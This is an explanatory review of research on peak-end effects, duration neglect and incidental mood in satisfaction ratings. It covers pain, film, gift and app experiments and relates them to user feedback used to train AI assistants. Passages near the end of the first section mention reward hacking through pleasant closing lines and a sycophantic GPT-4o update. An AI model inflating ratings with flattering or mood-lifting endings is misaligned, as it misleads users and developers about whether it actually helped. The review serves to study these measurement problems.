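# Peak-end effects and mood induction before satisfaction judgments

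## What does a satisfaction rating measure?

A satisfaction rating is a judgment of how good an experience was, given as a number, a row of stars or a click. Psychologists have described two ways such judgments can differ from the experience itself. People who rate something after it is over may give extra weight to its most intense moment and its ending, a pattern known as the peak-end effect. Their rating may also reflect their mood at the time they give it. The early research was on pain, short films and life satisfaction. It is now also relevant to AI assistants, because the companies that run them collect ratings of conversations and train on some of those ratings.

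### Moments and verdicts

A momentary rating reports how a person feels at a given point during an experience. A retrospective rating is a single judgment of the whole experience, made afterward. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, collected both from the same people. While a film clip played, viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt, and a computer recorded the knob's position every second. When the clip ended, they marked a point on a line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

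A rating given after an experience can differ from ratings given during it. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) pointed out in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* that the later rating depends on memory and evaluation, both of which are fallible. They reported that most participants would rather repeat a longer painful trial with a milder ending than a shorter one without that ending.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Wakker and Sarin, later put the distinction in economic terms in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). They used "utility" as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had, to mean pleasure and pain, and called this experienced utility. The total experienced utility of an episode is roughly how good or bad each moment feels, added up over time. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the episode to have been.

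The three authors derive the sum from conditions that most people would accept: a neutral stretch adds nothing to the total, making any moment better never makes the total worse, and replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better. These conditions imply that order is irrelevant, so a good minute at the end counts exactly as much as a good minute in the middle. The sum can ignore order because any effect of order should already appear in the momentary ratings. For example, if a user feels relief when a long problem is finally solved, that relief raises the rating of that moment.

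Kahneman and colleagues offer the sum as a standard only where someone has already decided that feelings are the right thing to judge by. It is doubtful that they are for much of what people ask of an AI assistant. Someone who wants to know whether a tax deduction applies needs a correct answer more than a pleasant conversation, and may not find out for months whether the answer was right. A rating can therefore misreport how the conversation felt, and even an accurate report of that feeling can be a poor guide to whether the conversation helped.

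### The peak-end rule

The peak is the moment of strongest feeling in an experience, good or bad. The end is the last moment, or the last part, before the person judges it. In a conversation with an assistant the natural unit is the turn, meaning one message from the user together with the assistant's reply. Suppose a user scores each of *n* turns as it happens, and call the scores u₁, u₂, and so on up to uₙ. Three summaries are then available:

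- Sum = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Mean = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Peak-end score = (u_peak + uₙ) / 2

The peak-end rule is the claim that retrospective ratings follow the peak and the end of an experience more closely than its other moments. In its simplest form, it predicts the rating from the plain average of those two. Fredrickson and Kahneman compared memory to a few snapshots rather than a film. In their model, a few moments get a lot of weight in the final rating and most get none.

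The table shows three versions of a five-turn conversation, scored out of 10, with 5 as neutral. The first is the original, the second has a better last turn, and the third keeps the original last turn but adds a mildly pleasant goodbye after it.

| Scores, turn by turn | Sum | Mean | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 8, 6, 4 | 30 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 6, 6, 8, 6, 8 | 34 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| 6, 6, 8, 6, 4, 6 | 36 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

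(A sum makes proper sense only when zero means "neither good nor bad". Subtracting the neutral 5 from every score first gives totals of 5, 9 and 6, in the same order as the rows.)

In the original conversation, the mean and the peak-end score are both 6, so a final rating of 6 would fit either. Raising the last of the five turns from 4 to 8 raises the mean by 0.8, a fifth of the improvement, but raises the peak-end score by 2.0. The 1.2-point difference is overweighting, meaning influence on the rating beyond the moment's equal share in the average. In a conversation of twenty turns, the same improvement would raise the mean by only 0.2 but would still raise the peak-end score by 2.0 if the peak stayed the same. A last turn good enough to become the peak counts twice in the peak-end score. If the last of the five turns scored 10, the mean would be 7.2 and the peak-end score would be 10.

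The row with the goodbye matters most for AI assistants. The extra turn scores a 6, which equals the conversation's average, so the mean stays the same. But the peak-end score rises by one point because the conversation now ends on a 6 instead of a 4.

Fredrickson and Kahneman define duration neglect as the finding that an experience's length has little or no independent effect on its retrospective rating. Length can still have an indirect effect. A long film may grow tedious, which lowers the momentary ratings and therefore the retrospective one. They claim that length adds almost nothing once those momentary ratings are known.

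In a study by Varey and Kahneman, people read a stranger's discomfort scores, taken every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. They reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. This shows that people do not add up the scores, since the sum rises from 15 to 19. It is weaker evidence against averaging, because the mean also improves, from 5 to 4.75, though the peak-end score improves much more, from 8 to 6. To show that people overweight the ending, researchers have to measure how far the judgment moves and compare that with the change the average alone would produce.

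Kahneman and colleagues noted that the experiments they reviewed all used short episodes in which people were passive, and that none mixed pleasant with unpleasant moments. A conversation with an assistant can last an hour, the user takes an active part, and annoyance and relief can follow each other within a minute. The peak-end rule may still apply to such conversations, but we can't tell from those experiments.

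### The mood in which people answer

A mood is a mild, fairly lasting feeling that is not about anything in particular. A mood is incidental to a judgment if the person is in that mood while judging but the thing being judged did not cause it. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving child. The feelings the child arouses are integral to the decision whether to donate, while the feelings from the sun and the ice cream are incidental but may still affect it.

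The usual explanation is misattribution, which means taking a feeling with one cause as evidence about something else. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, argues that people often judge something by asking themselves, "How do I feel about this?" This shortcut is sensible when the feeling comes from the thing being judged. But people notice their feelings more readily than the sources of those feelings, and tend to assume that whatever they feel is about whatever they are attending to. When they trace a feeling to another source, rightly or wrongly, they discount it. Researchers study misattribution with a mood induction, a procedure that improves or worsens people's mood before they judge something. For instance, Schwarz and Gerald Clore had participants recall and describe a happy or a sad event before asking how satisfied they were with their lives.

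The good feeling left by an assistant's cheerful sign-off can be integral or incidental to a satisfaction rating, depending on what the user is rating. The sign-off is part of the conversation, so the feeling is integral to a rating of the whole conversation, but it is incidental to a judgment of whether the assistant fixed the user's printer. Schwarz makes the general point that what people conclude from a feeling depends on the question they are answering, and a user asked "How was your chat?" could be answering either one.

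### How an ending can raise a rating

An ending can raise a rating by making the experience better. The last turn may contain the fix that works, or it may simply be pleasant. Either way, it is part of the experience, so it would raise even a simple average of every moment.

People can then give the ending more credit than this when they look back. In the five-turn example, the extra credit is the 1.2 points by which the peak-end score exceeds the mean.

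The ending can also lift the user's mood just before the rating prompt appears, and the user may mistake that mood for a judgment of the help they received. This can happen even if they remember every turn accurately. In principle, researchers can distinguish this mood effect from a memory bias. Pointing out the source of the mood or waiting for it to pass should weaken its effect on the rating, but neither step obviously changes which moments the user remembers.

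For anyone comparing two assistants, the moods that users bring from elsewhere are a smaller worry than a mood that one assistant reliably creates in its last message. If the company assigns users at random, good and bad days should fall about equally on both assistants and largely cancel over many ratings. The mood that one assistant creates affects only its own ratings, so collecting more of them doesn't remove the effect.

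Three claims are easily confused. The first is that conversations with good endings get good ratings. This would also be true if ratings reflected the average quality of all turns, so a correlation between last turns and ratings does not show that endings are special. The second, stronger claim is that endings count for more than their share, and testing it requires some measure of the other turns. The third is that an assistant has learned to exploit endings. This is a claim about its training and needs evidence from the assistant's behavior, however well established the facts about human memory are.

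### From a click to a trained assistant

AI products collect satisfaction feedback in several forms. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building chat agents, users can give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and an optional survey at the end of the conversation asks for one to five stars. Microsoft's *Collecting feedback from users* warns developers not to confuse the two. Ada, which sells customer-service agents, shows its survey when the user closes the chat. According to Ada's *CSAT survey configuration*, a 4 or 5 on the five-point scale counts as a positive review and a 3 as a negative one, so a small rise from 3 to 4 changes how the review is classified. Ada also offers a much narrower yes-or-no question about whether the agent resolved the issue.

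Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The distinction between a momentary rating, such as a thumb or a heart on a single response, and a retrospective one, such as the star survey, is not always clear in practice. Han and colleagues observed that people often use hearts to close a conversation on a warm note, and such a heart may be thanks for the whole exchange.

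Companies don't train on every rating. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when a ChatGPT user gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates a response this way, and may train on it. But users of Claude Code, its programming tool, are sometimes asked "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic's *Data usage* says the company does not train on the answers. Ratings that aren't used for training can still matter, because companies also use ratings to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, when it tests a possible new version on a small number of users.

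OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which developers give the model a prompt, score its responses with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

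Users cannot rate every trial response in such a loop, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings or reactions, and use its predictions as the score. Han and colleagues built theirs from a million examples. Each consisted of a response, the user's latest prompt, up to ten earlier turns, and a label *y*: 1 if the user had left a heart, 0 if not. Hearts are so rare that the team raised their share of the examples to 10%. The model outputs a probability *p* that a response will get a heart, and training reduces the loss

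−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

which is small when the model gives high probabilities to responses that got hearts and low ones to the rest. The assistant then wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, and the developers updated it toward the one that scored best. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each with its own prompts, pulled on the assistant at the same time.

A 0 in these data mostly means that the user did nothing, which even a well-served user might do. A 1 doesn't show whether the response solved the problem, stood out in memory because it came last, or put the user in a good mood. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and call hearts a practical proxy for satisfaction. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, which is evidence that hearts are associated with returning but only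 indirect evidence that they are associated with having been helped.

When a proxy diverges from its target, training can lead to reward hacking, in which the assistant raises the measured reward without delivering what the reward was meant to measure. An example would be a closing line that earns hearts but doesn't help anyone.

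## Does a better ending raise the rating of an otherwise identical experience?

A pleasant closing line can earn an undeserved favorable rating only if endings affect ratings. Researchers have tested whether they do by changing the ending of an experience and comparing how people judged the different versions. The best evidence comes from studies of pain, which people remember as less bad if it eases before it stops. There are fewer experiments on pleasant experiences, and their results conflict.

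### Three ways to change an ending

Researchers have changed endings by adding a final stretch, reordering the same parts, or decorating the last step. Some of these changes also make the whole experience better or worse, which affects what a change in the rating can prove.

| Manipulation | Earlier part | Sum of all moments | Average of all moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a milder stretch to pain | Unchanged | Worse | Better, if the new stretch is milder than the average so far |
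| Add a weaker item to something pleasant | Unchanged | Better | Worse, if the new item is weaker than the average so far |
| Put the same items in a different order | Same items, new positions | Same | Same |
| Decorate the last step | Unchanged | Slightly better | Slightly better |

Like the 2-5-8-4 example, experiments that add a milder stretch to pain can show that people don't add up the moments, but they can't rule out averaging. Reordering the parts is in principle the cleanest test because it changes neither the sum nor the average. But the order can change how each part feels; for example, a lollipop may disappoint someone who has just received a chocolate bar.

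### Pain that eases off

In Kahneman and colleagues' cold-water experiment, 32 male students each held a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial used the other hand and began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree. Most students found the extra 30 seconds less painful, but still painful. The researchers varied which trial came first and gave no hint that the two would differ. The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. The long one was chosen by 22 of the 32 (69%).

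During both trials, the students reported their discomfort on a dial from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the first minute was practically the same in both. Over the next half-minute of the long trial, average discomfort fell by 2.65 points. This relief seems to explain the choices. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 (81%) chose the long trial. Of the 11 who felt little or no relief, only 5 did. Relief was not randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, but a general preference for longer trials would not explain the difference between the two groups.

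Using a dial might draw attention to the worst and last moments, so Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Across both versions, 46 of 69 people, or two thirds, chose it. None would have done so if they had simply minimized their pain, and about half would have if they had not cared either way.

On average, the students correctly judged that the long trial had lasted longer, but they also judged that it had caused less discomfort overall. The second judgment must be wrong, because the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of the students, after 60 seconds in cold water, would have chosen another half-minute in it over a dry towel. They argue that the students chose the long trial because they remembered it more favorably.

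Average discomfort could also explain these choices, since the extra 30 seconds may have been milder than the first 60. Kahneman and colleagues do not report the average for each trial.

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with 682 hospital outpatients who were having their large bowel examined with a flexible camera tube. For a random half of the patients, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which prolonged the discomfort but made the last few minutes less painful. Doctors opened the sealed envelope with each patient's assignment only at the final stage of the procedure, so the assignment could not influence what they did earlier. Patients never learned which group they were in.

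Patients reported their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10. After the sedatives wore off, they marked their total discomfort on a 10-centimeter line. The peak-end scores in the table are calculated from the group averages.

| | Standard ending (345 patients) | Extended ending (337 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
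| Peak-end score | 5.30 | 4.85 |
| Remembered total discomfort | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The extended ending lowered remembered discomfort by half a point. Patients who had it also ranked colonoscopy as less unpleasant in a list of experiences that included a visit to the dentist and two days in bed with the flu. Colonoscopy ranked as the worst item for 14.0% of patients with the standard ending and 8.3% of those with the extended ending.

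The trial shows that a milder ending improves the memory of a painful procedure, but the table doesn't establish that patients gave the ending more weight than its share of the procedure's length. Average pain differed by only 0.2 points, while the peak-end score differed by 0.45, which is much closer to the half-point change in memory. However, patients rated pain during the procedure and their memory of it on different scales, and the half-point change is itself uncertain. Judging by how widely the ratings varied, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, a range that includes 0.2.

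The differences between patients give some reason for caution about the effect of a better ending. Remembered discomfort correlated most strongly with average pain (0.56), then with peak pain (0.44). Its correlation with pain in the last three minutes (0.33) was about the same as with pain in the first three (0.32).

The trial's main purpose was to see whether better memories of the procedure would bring more patients back. Redelmeier and colleagues followed patients through billing records for a median of 5.3 years. In the extended group, 53% returned, compared with 48% in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and whether it had found anything abnormal. After adjustment, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, with a confidence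 interval from 2% to 96%.

The reason to adjust was that, by chance, the extended group contained fewer patients with an earlier colonoscopy and fewer with abnormal findings, and such patients are the most likely to return. But the main analysis was the unadjusted comparison, which found no clear effect. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, an analysis of whether doctors may ethically do this, Armitage (2025) describes the return rates as significantly higher without mentioning the adjustment.

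Any effect on behavior may be limited to people who are undecided about returning. Among patients with few reasons to return, 43% of the extended group came back, compared with 32% of the standard group. Among those with more reasons, the figures were 72% and 71%. A patient whose doctor has found polyps will presumably come back however the last examination ended. This subgroup comparison needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

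### Films that go on longer

Fredrickson and Kahneman varied the length of an experience but did not control how it ended. They chose six pleasant and six unpleasant film clips with no plot, and made a short version of each from roughly its first third. Each of 32 students saw half of the clips in the short version and half in the long one. Momentary ratings ran from −7 to 7 and overall ratings from 0 to 100.

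The unpleasant clips grew worse as they went on. Average feeling at the end was −2.96 in the short versions and −4.00 in the long ones, and overall discomfort rose from 55 to 65. Overall pleasure was 50 for the short pleasant clips and 53 for versions three times as long, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Two of the pleasant clips became less enjoyable toward the end, so they come closest to testing the effect of an ending. One showed waves breaking on a beach. Viewers rated their feelings at 2.75 after 29 seconds, but for those who watched for 100 seconds, the rating had fallen to 1.31 by the end. These viewers gave the clip an overall rating of 45, compared with 51 for the short version, even though their feelings had stayed positive throughout and their best moment was slightly better. The longer version of a clip of a puppy playing with a flower also got a lower overall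 rating, 30 compared with 34. Only 16 people saw each version, and the average of the ratings over the whole clip may have fallen as well.

In a second experiment, 96 students watched the same clips and ranked them at the end of the session. Half knew about the ranking beforehand, and they ranked the long versions of the unpleasant clips about one place worse than the short versions. The other half, who had to rank from memory, ranked the long versions only half a place worse. Length mattered even less when students relied on memory, which supports duration neglect but provides little evidence about the effect of endings.

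The correlations do not isolate the effect of endings either. With the peak held constant, feelings at the end of a clip correlated modestly with the overall rating for pleasant clips (0.25) and practically not at all for unpleasant ones (0.04). The unpleasant clips kept getting worse, so the peak usually came near the end, and Fredrickson and Kahneman could not separate the two. Separating them requires deliberately changing the ending.

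### Gifts in a different order

Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008) tested the peak-end rule with gifts. Mah and Bernstein (2019) describe these experiments and try to repeat them in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*. In one experiment, students who received a great DVD followed by an average one were less satisfied than students who received only the great one. In the other, children trick-or-treating on Halloween were less happy with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. If this holds in general, adding a small pleasant extra at the end can lower a rating.

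The difference in the candy study was very large, at 1.35 standard deviations. But Mah and Bernstein calculated that, because the study was so small, it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, compared with about 53% for the DVD study. Studies this small tend to overestimate the size of the effects they detect.

Mah and Bernstein ran three larger experiments, with 988 people in the final analysis. In the first two, the better gift was a Mars bar and the weaker one a lollipop. In the third, at a science center, children aged 8 to 15 received magnetic rocks, a wooden craft stick, or both. People gave ratings on a seven-point scale of smiley faces.

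| Experiment | Better gift only | Weaker gift only | Better, then weaker | Weaker, then better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy, ages 2 to 97 (560 people) | 5.72 | 4.53 | 5.76 | 5.59 |
| Candy, students (203 people) | 6.02 | 5.08 | 5.90 | 5.68 |
| Toys, ages 8 to 15 (118 people) | 6.04 | 3.70 | 5.50 | 5.46 |

The first comparison is between one good gift and the same gift followed by a weaker one. In the first experiment, the peak-end score for the pair would be about 5.1, the average of the two candies' ratings. The actual rating was 5.76, no lower than for the Mars bar alone. The second experiment gave nearly the same result. In the third, children who received both toys were about half a point less happy than those who received only the rocks, but the groups had only 22 and 23 children, so the difference could be due to chance.

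The last two columns of the table matter more because they show the same gifts in different orders. The peak-end rule predicts higher ratings when the better gift comes last, since it is then both the peak and the end. In all three experiments, the average rating was slightly higher when the better gift came first, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The results therefore provide no evidence that a better ending raises ratings. With candy, people seem to have rated the pair by its better item, regardless of order, rather than by a sum, an average or a peak-end score.

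Mah and Bernstein also calculated how strongly the data supported a peak-end effect or its absence. The evidence favored no effect by about 12 to 1 in the first experiment and 3 to 1 in the second, but slightly favored an effect in the third, by about 2 to 1. Across all three, it favored no effect by about 8 to 1. The third experiment also included 107 younger children, but they liked a brown paper bag about as much as a glass rock, so their ratings could not test the peak-end rule.

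In the first experiment, the researchers asked only about 40% of the people which candy they preferred. Some of the rest may have preferred the lollipop, which would make the results less clear. Outside the youngest group, though, roughly 80% or more of those who answered preferred the Mars bar.

A bigger limitation is that a gift of candy is barely an experience with a beginning and an end. People received one or two items, did not eat them, and rated them at once, presumably with the candy still in front of them, so they had little to remember or forget. Mah and Bernstein accept that an effect might appear after a delay, and they did not repeat the DVD experiment, in which some time passed between the gifts. Their result is strong evidence against a peak-end effect for small gifts, but only weak evidence against one for an evening out or an hour-long conversation. *All’s well that ends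 (and peaks) well?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found strong support for the peak-end rule overall.

The other research on pleasant experiences that Mah and Bernstein review is also mixed. In one study, people rated a fictional life that ended early on a very happy note as more desirable than the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less happy. This is the same design as the chocolate bar and the bubblegum, except that people judged a written description instead of their own experience. Other studies have found peak-end effects in pleasant study sessions, but little or none in memories of meals and vacations. *Retrospective evaluations of playful experiences* reports two field experiments at a videogame arcade, where overall ratings followed how players felt at the end, and the meaning of the final moment also mattered.

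### Decorating the last page of an app

A recent experiment is closer to what a software company might do. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, had Chinese students learn eight English words with a commercial vocabulary app. After the last word, the app showed a page announcing that the task was complete, then a final check-in page confirming the day's study. Xie and Li decorated versions of both pages with warmer colors and a cute cartoon character. They randomly assigned 56 students to four groups of 14, which saw decorations on neither page, only the completion page, only the check-in page, or both. The words and the learning pages were the same for everyone.

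Afterward, students rated how pleasant the whole experience had been on a scale from −4 to 4. The average was 1.60 when both pages were plain, 2.60 when only the completion page was decorated, and 2.69 when only the final page was. Xie and Li report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside the variation due to other factors. It was 0.22 for the final page and 0.18 for the completion page, both considered large.

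Students who saw both decorated pages gave an average rating of 2.87, lower than the 3.7 or so expected if the two gains were additive. Xie and Li suggest that ratings may have been approaching a ceiling, or that a second positive cue adds little when there is already a strong one.

The researchers chose the completion page as a likely peak because 6 of 16 students in an earlier study had their best moment there, and no other page got more than two votes. But this page came after all the learning was over, so both decorations were part of the close. The experiment shows that a nicer close can raise the overall rating, but without a decorated page in the middle for comparison, it doesn't show that the same decoration would have achieved less earlier on.

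The size of the effect suggests that people overweight the ending. Based on figures from the earlier study, the eight-word task had about 19 pages. Decorating the final page raised that page's rating by 1.14 points. If the overall rating were an equal average of all 19 pages, this change alone would have raised it by only 0.06 points. The overall rating rose by 0.68 points, averaged over the groups with plain and decorated completion pages.

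The procedure may have inflated this number. Before giving their overall rating, students watched a recording of their session and rated it page by page. The decorated check-in page was therefore the last thing they saw and scored, and they could easily have carried that score over to the overall rating. Kahneman and colleagues addressed a similar worry in the cold-water research by dropping the dial in their second experiment, but Xie and Li had no group that skipped the replay. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had only 14 students, and someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

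Xie and Li also tested how many words the students remembered. Students who saw two plain pages recalled 87.6% of the words, compared with 89.9% when only the final page was decorated, 91.4% when only the completion page was decorated, and 95.6% when both were. Only the difference between two plain pages and two decorated pages was statistically reliable, and it amounts to about two thirds of a word out of eight. The decorations appeared after the learning had finished, so they could not have helped students take in the words, though a better mood might have led them to try harder on the test.

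The final page alone raised the rating by more than a point, without reliably improving what students had learned. This is roughly the combination to worry about in an AI assistant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit to learning. The students also rated how pleasant the task felt and were not asked how well the app had taught them.

### Knowing that it is the end

Some experiments vary only whether people recognize the ending as an ending. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe a 1991 study by Fredrickson in which participants talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Some believed they would not continue after that day, while others expected to continue on another day. Participants' opinions of the whole relationship closely matched how they had felt during the last conversation if they thought it was over, but not if they expected to continue. The last conversation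 was equally recent for both groups, so recency can't explain the difference.

This is the only experiment here about conversation, but it involved two people getting to know each other rather than one helping the other with a task. It suggests that the last turn before a rating prompt may have less influence if the user plans to come back to the problem the next day.

People may also enjoy something more at the time if they know it is the last in a series. The University of Michigan's *Experiences are better when we know they're about to end* describes a chocolate tasting that psychologists Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth ran with 52 students, who did not know in advance how many chocolates they would get. O'Brien and Ellsworth say people often view last moments positively simply because they signal the end. If so, part of an ending's effect on ratings comes from real enjoyment at the time.

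### Which endings have causal support

The strongest evidence that a better ending raises ratings comes from experiments that added a milder stretch to the end of a painful experience. This changed people's choices in the laboratory and patients' memories in a hospital, but it is doubtful that it affected whether the patients came back. The experiments show that people do not judge a painful experience by its total pain. It is less clear whether the ending affects their judgment more than it would if they averaged the pain over the whole experience.

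The gift experiments don't support the idea that people rate a pleasant experience higher when the better part comes last, though one small study suggests that an embellished ending raises ratings. A frustrating session with an AI assistant may have more in common with the painful episodes than with receiving a free chocolate bar. If so, a softer ending would raise ratings most for conversations that had gone badly.

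## How much do peaks and endings count beyond the average?

Researchers have also tested the peak-end rule without changing anyone's experience. They collect momentary ratings, then ask for a retrospective rating and work out which moments best predict it. This lets them study whole days, weeks and months, whose endings they couldn't control. In most of these studies, the average of all the moments is the best single predictor. The peak and the end often improve the prediction, but usually not by much, and how much depends on the feeling and the wording of the question.

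### Why good endings go with good ratings

An ending is one of the moments that make up the average, so the two correlate even if nothing connects one moment to the next. If the *n* turns of a conversation vary equally and independently, the correlation between the last turn and the mean is 1/√n, or 0.45 for five turns. In practice moments are connected, because cheerful people are cheerful most of the time and a competent assistant is usually competent throughout. If any two turns have a correlation of ρ, the last turn's correlation with the mean becomes

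√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n].

If every pair of turns has a modest correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the correlation between the last turn and the mean of five turns is 0.66, up from 0.45 when the turns are uncorrelated. Real data look similar. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research on everyday feelings in which the mean correlated with ends at 0.60 to 0.69 and with peaks at 0.79 to 0.84.

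Suppose that users' final ratings correlate 0.8 with the mean of their turn-by-turn scores, and that the last turn's score correlates 0.65 with that mean. If the last turn affects the rating only as part of the mean, its correlation with the rating is 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52. Psychologists usually call a correlation of that size large, but the ending has no special weight in this example. Any other turn whose score correlated 0.65 with the mean would correlate just as strongly with the rating.

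In *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked 324 patients at a hospital in Xinjiang to rate the end of their visit, its most notable moments and the rest of the process. Ratings of the end had the highest correlation with trust in the doctor, at 0.86, but the process had 0.84 and the notable moments 0.83. Patients gave all these ratings in one questionnaire, and Li and colleagues warn that a general impression of the visit may have influenced every answer. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of the ending from the effect of liking the whole visit.

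### Separating the ending from the average

The usual solution is a regression that includes the mean:

rating = a + b × mean + c × peak + d × end.

Every turn, including the peak and the end, contributes to the mean, which gives it a weight of b/n. The peak and the end also have extra weights, c and d. If people just average, c and d are both zero. If they follow the simplest peak-end rule, b is zero and c and d are each one half. If they overweight the end, d is greater than zero. In a five-turn conversation with b = 0.8, c = 0 and d = 0.1, improving the last turn by one point raises the predicted rating by 0.26, compared with 0.16 for any other turn.

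Studies use different scales, so researchers often report standardized weights. A standardized weight is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted rating changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. With only the mean and the end in the equation, the standardized weight of the end is

(r_RE − r_RM × r_ME) / (1 − r_ME²),

where r_RE is the correlation between rating and end, r_RM the correlation between rating and mean, and r_ME the correlation between mean and end. The top line is the observed correlation minus the one that averaging alone would produce. In the example above, an observed correlation of 0.52 gives the ending a weight of exactly zero. If the observed correlation were 0.62, the weight would be 0.10 / 0.58, or about 0.17.

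A regression of this kind can detect extra weight but not its cause. Something that affects both the last momentary rating and the final judgment, such as the person's mood that afternoon, would also show up as extra weight on the end.

### A tie between two summaries

In their meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Balca Alaybek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.581 for the peak-end effect on retrospective ratings (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), which accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. The effect was stronger than those of the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend over time and the amount of variation between moments. Duration had practically no effect, as duration neglect predicts.

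But the effect of the average was about as large as the peak-end effect. So although the meta-analysis is good evidence that the peak and end alone can predict a rating well, it does little to show that people ignore the rest of the experience.

The tie between the peak-end score and the average isn't quite what averaging predicts, either. If ratings depended only on the average, the peak-end score would correlate with them less strongly than the average does, unless the two summaries were nearly identical. Suppose both correlate 0.58 with ratings and 0.8 with each other. A regression would then give each a standardized weight of 0.32, which suggests that people's judgments partly reflect both. This conclusion is tentative because "comparable" effects may still differ somewhat, and the weights depend on how much the two summaries overlapped in the original studies.

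Xie and Li found a much clearer advantage for the peak-end score in the study before their experiment with decorated pages. Thirty-two students learned four or eight words with the vocabulary app. Their overall ratings correlated 0.76 with the average of the peak and the end, but only 0.31 with the average of all pages. This gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002) and is hard to explain by pure averaging. It was reliable among the 16 students who learned eight words but not among the 16 who learned four. As in the later experiment, though, the replay just before the overall rating may have inflated the last page's influence.

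### Four weeks of everyday happiness

Scharbert and colleagues ran the regression on a much larger dataset. In it, 1,889 people reported how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks, producing 131,575 momentary reports, or about 70 per person. The four samples were 1,057 people in Germany, 278 in Poland, and two groups of 222 and 332 young adults recruited mainly at German universities. Each report was a score from 1 to 6. A person's peak was their highest score and their end was their last one.

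Afterward, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy." In three of the samples, people also answered one of two more specific questions, chosen at random. Some rated the statement "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy." Others were reminded that they had been reporting their feelings and asked what their average response had been.

The correlations suggest some overweighting of the last report. Answers to the general question correlated 0.68 with the mean, and last reports correlated 0.63 with the mean. Averaging alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.43 between the last report and the answer, but the actual correlation was 0.51. For the question about the average response, the predicted and actual correlations were much closer, at 0.47 and 0.50.

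The table gives the standardized weights when the mean, the peak and the end are all in the regression. Scharbert and colleagues repeated the analysis with each person's best and last day, and then with their best and last week.

| Question | Peak and end measured as | Mean | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general | Single reports | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| In general | Days | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
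| In general | Weeks | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Past four weeks | Single reports | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Past four weeks | Days | 0.55 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Past four weeks | Weeks | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Average response | Single reports | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average response | Days | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Average response | Weeks | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The mean had the largest weight in every row. Of the 18 weights for peaks and ends, 10 were statistically significant: all six for the general question, the last report and last week for the question about the past four weeks, and the best day and best week for the question about the average response.

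Adding the best and last reports to the mean explained only a little more of the variation in answers. The share explained rose from 45.7% to 48.1% for the general question and by less than one percentage point for the other two. But one report out of 70 should hardly matter. For the general question, the results imply that a last report one scale point higher goes with an answer about 0.11 points higher, compared with about 0.009 for an ordinary report. The last report therefore counted roughly twelve times as much as an ordinary one, although all the ordinary reports together counted for far more.

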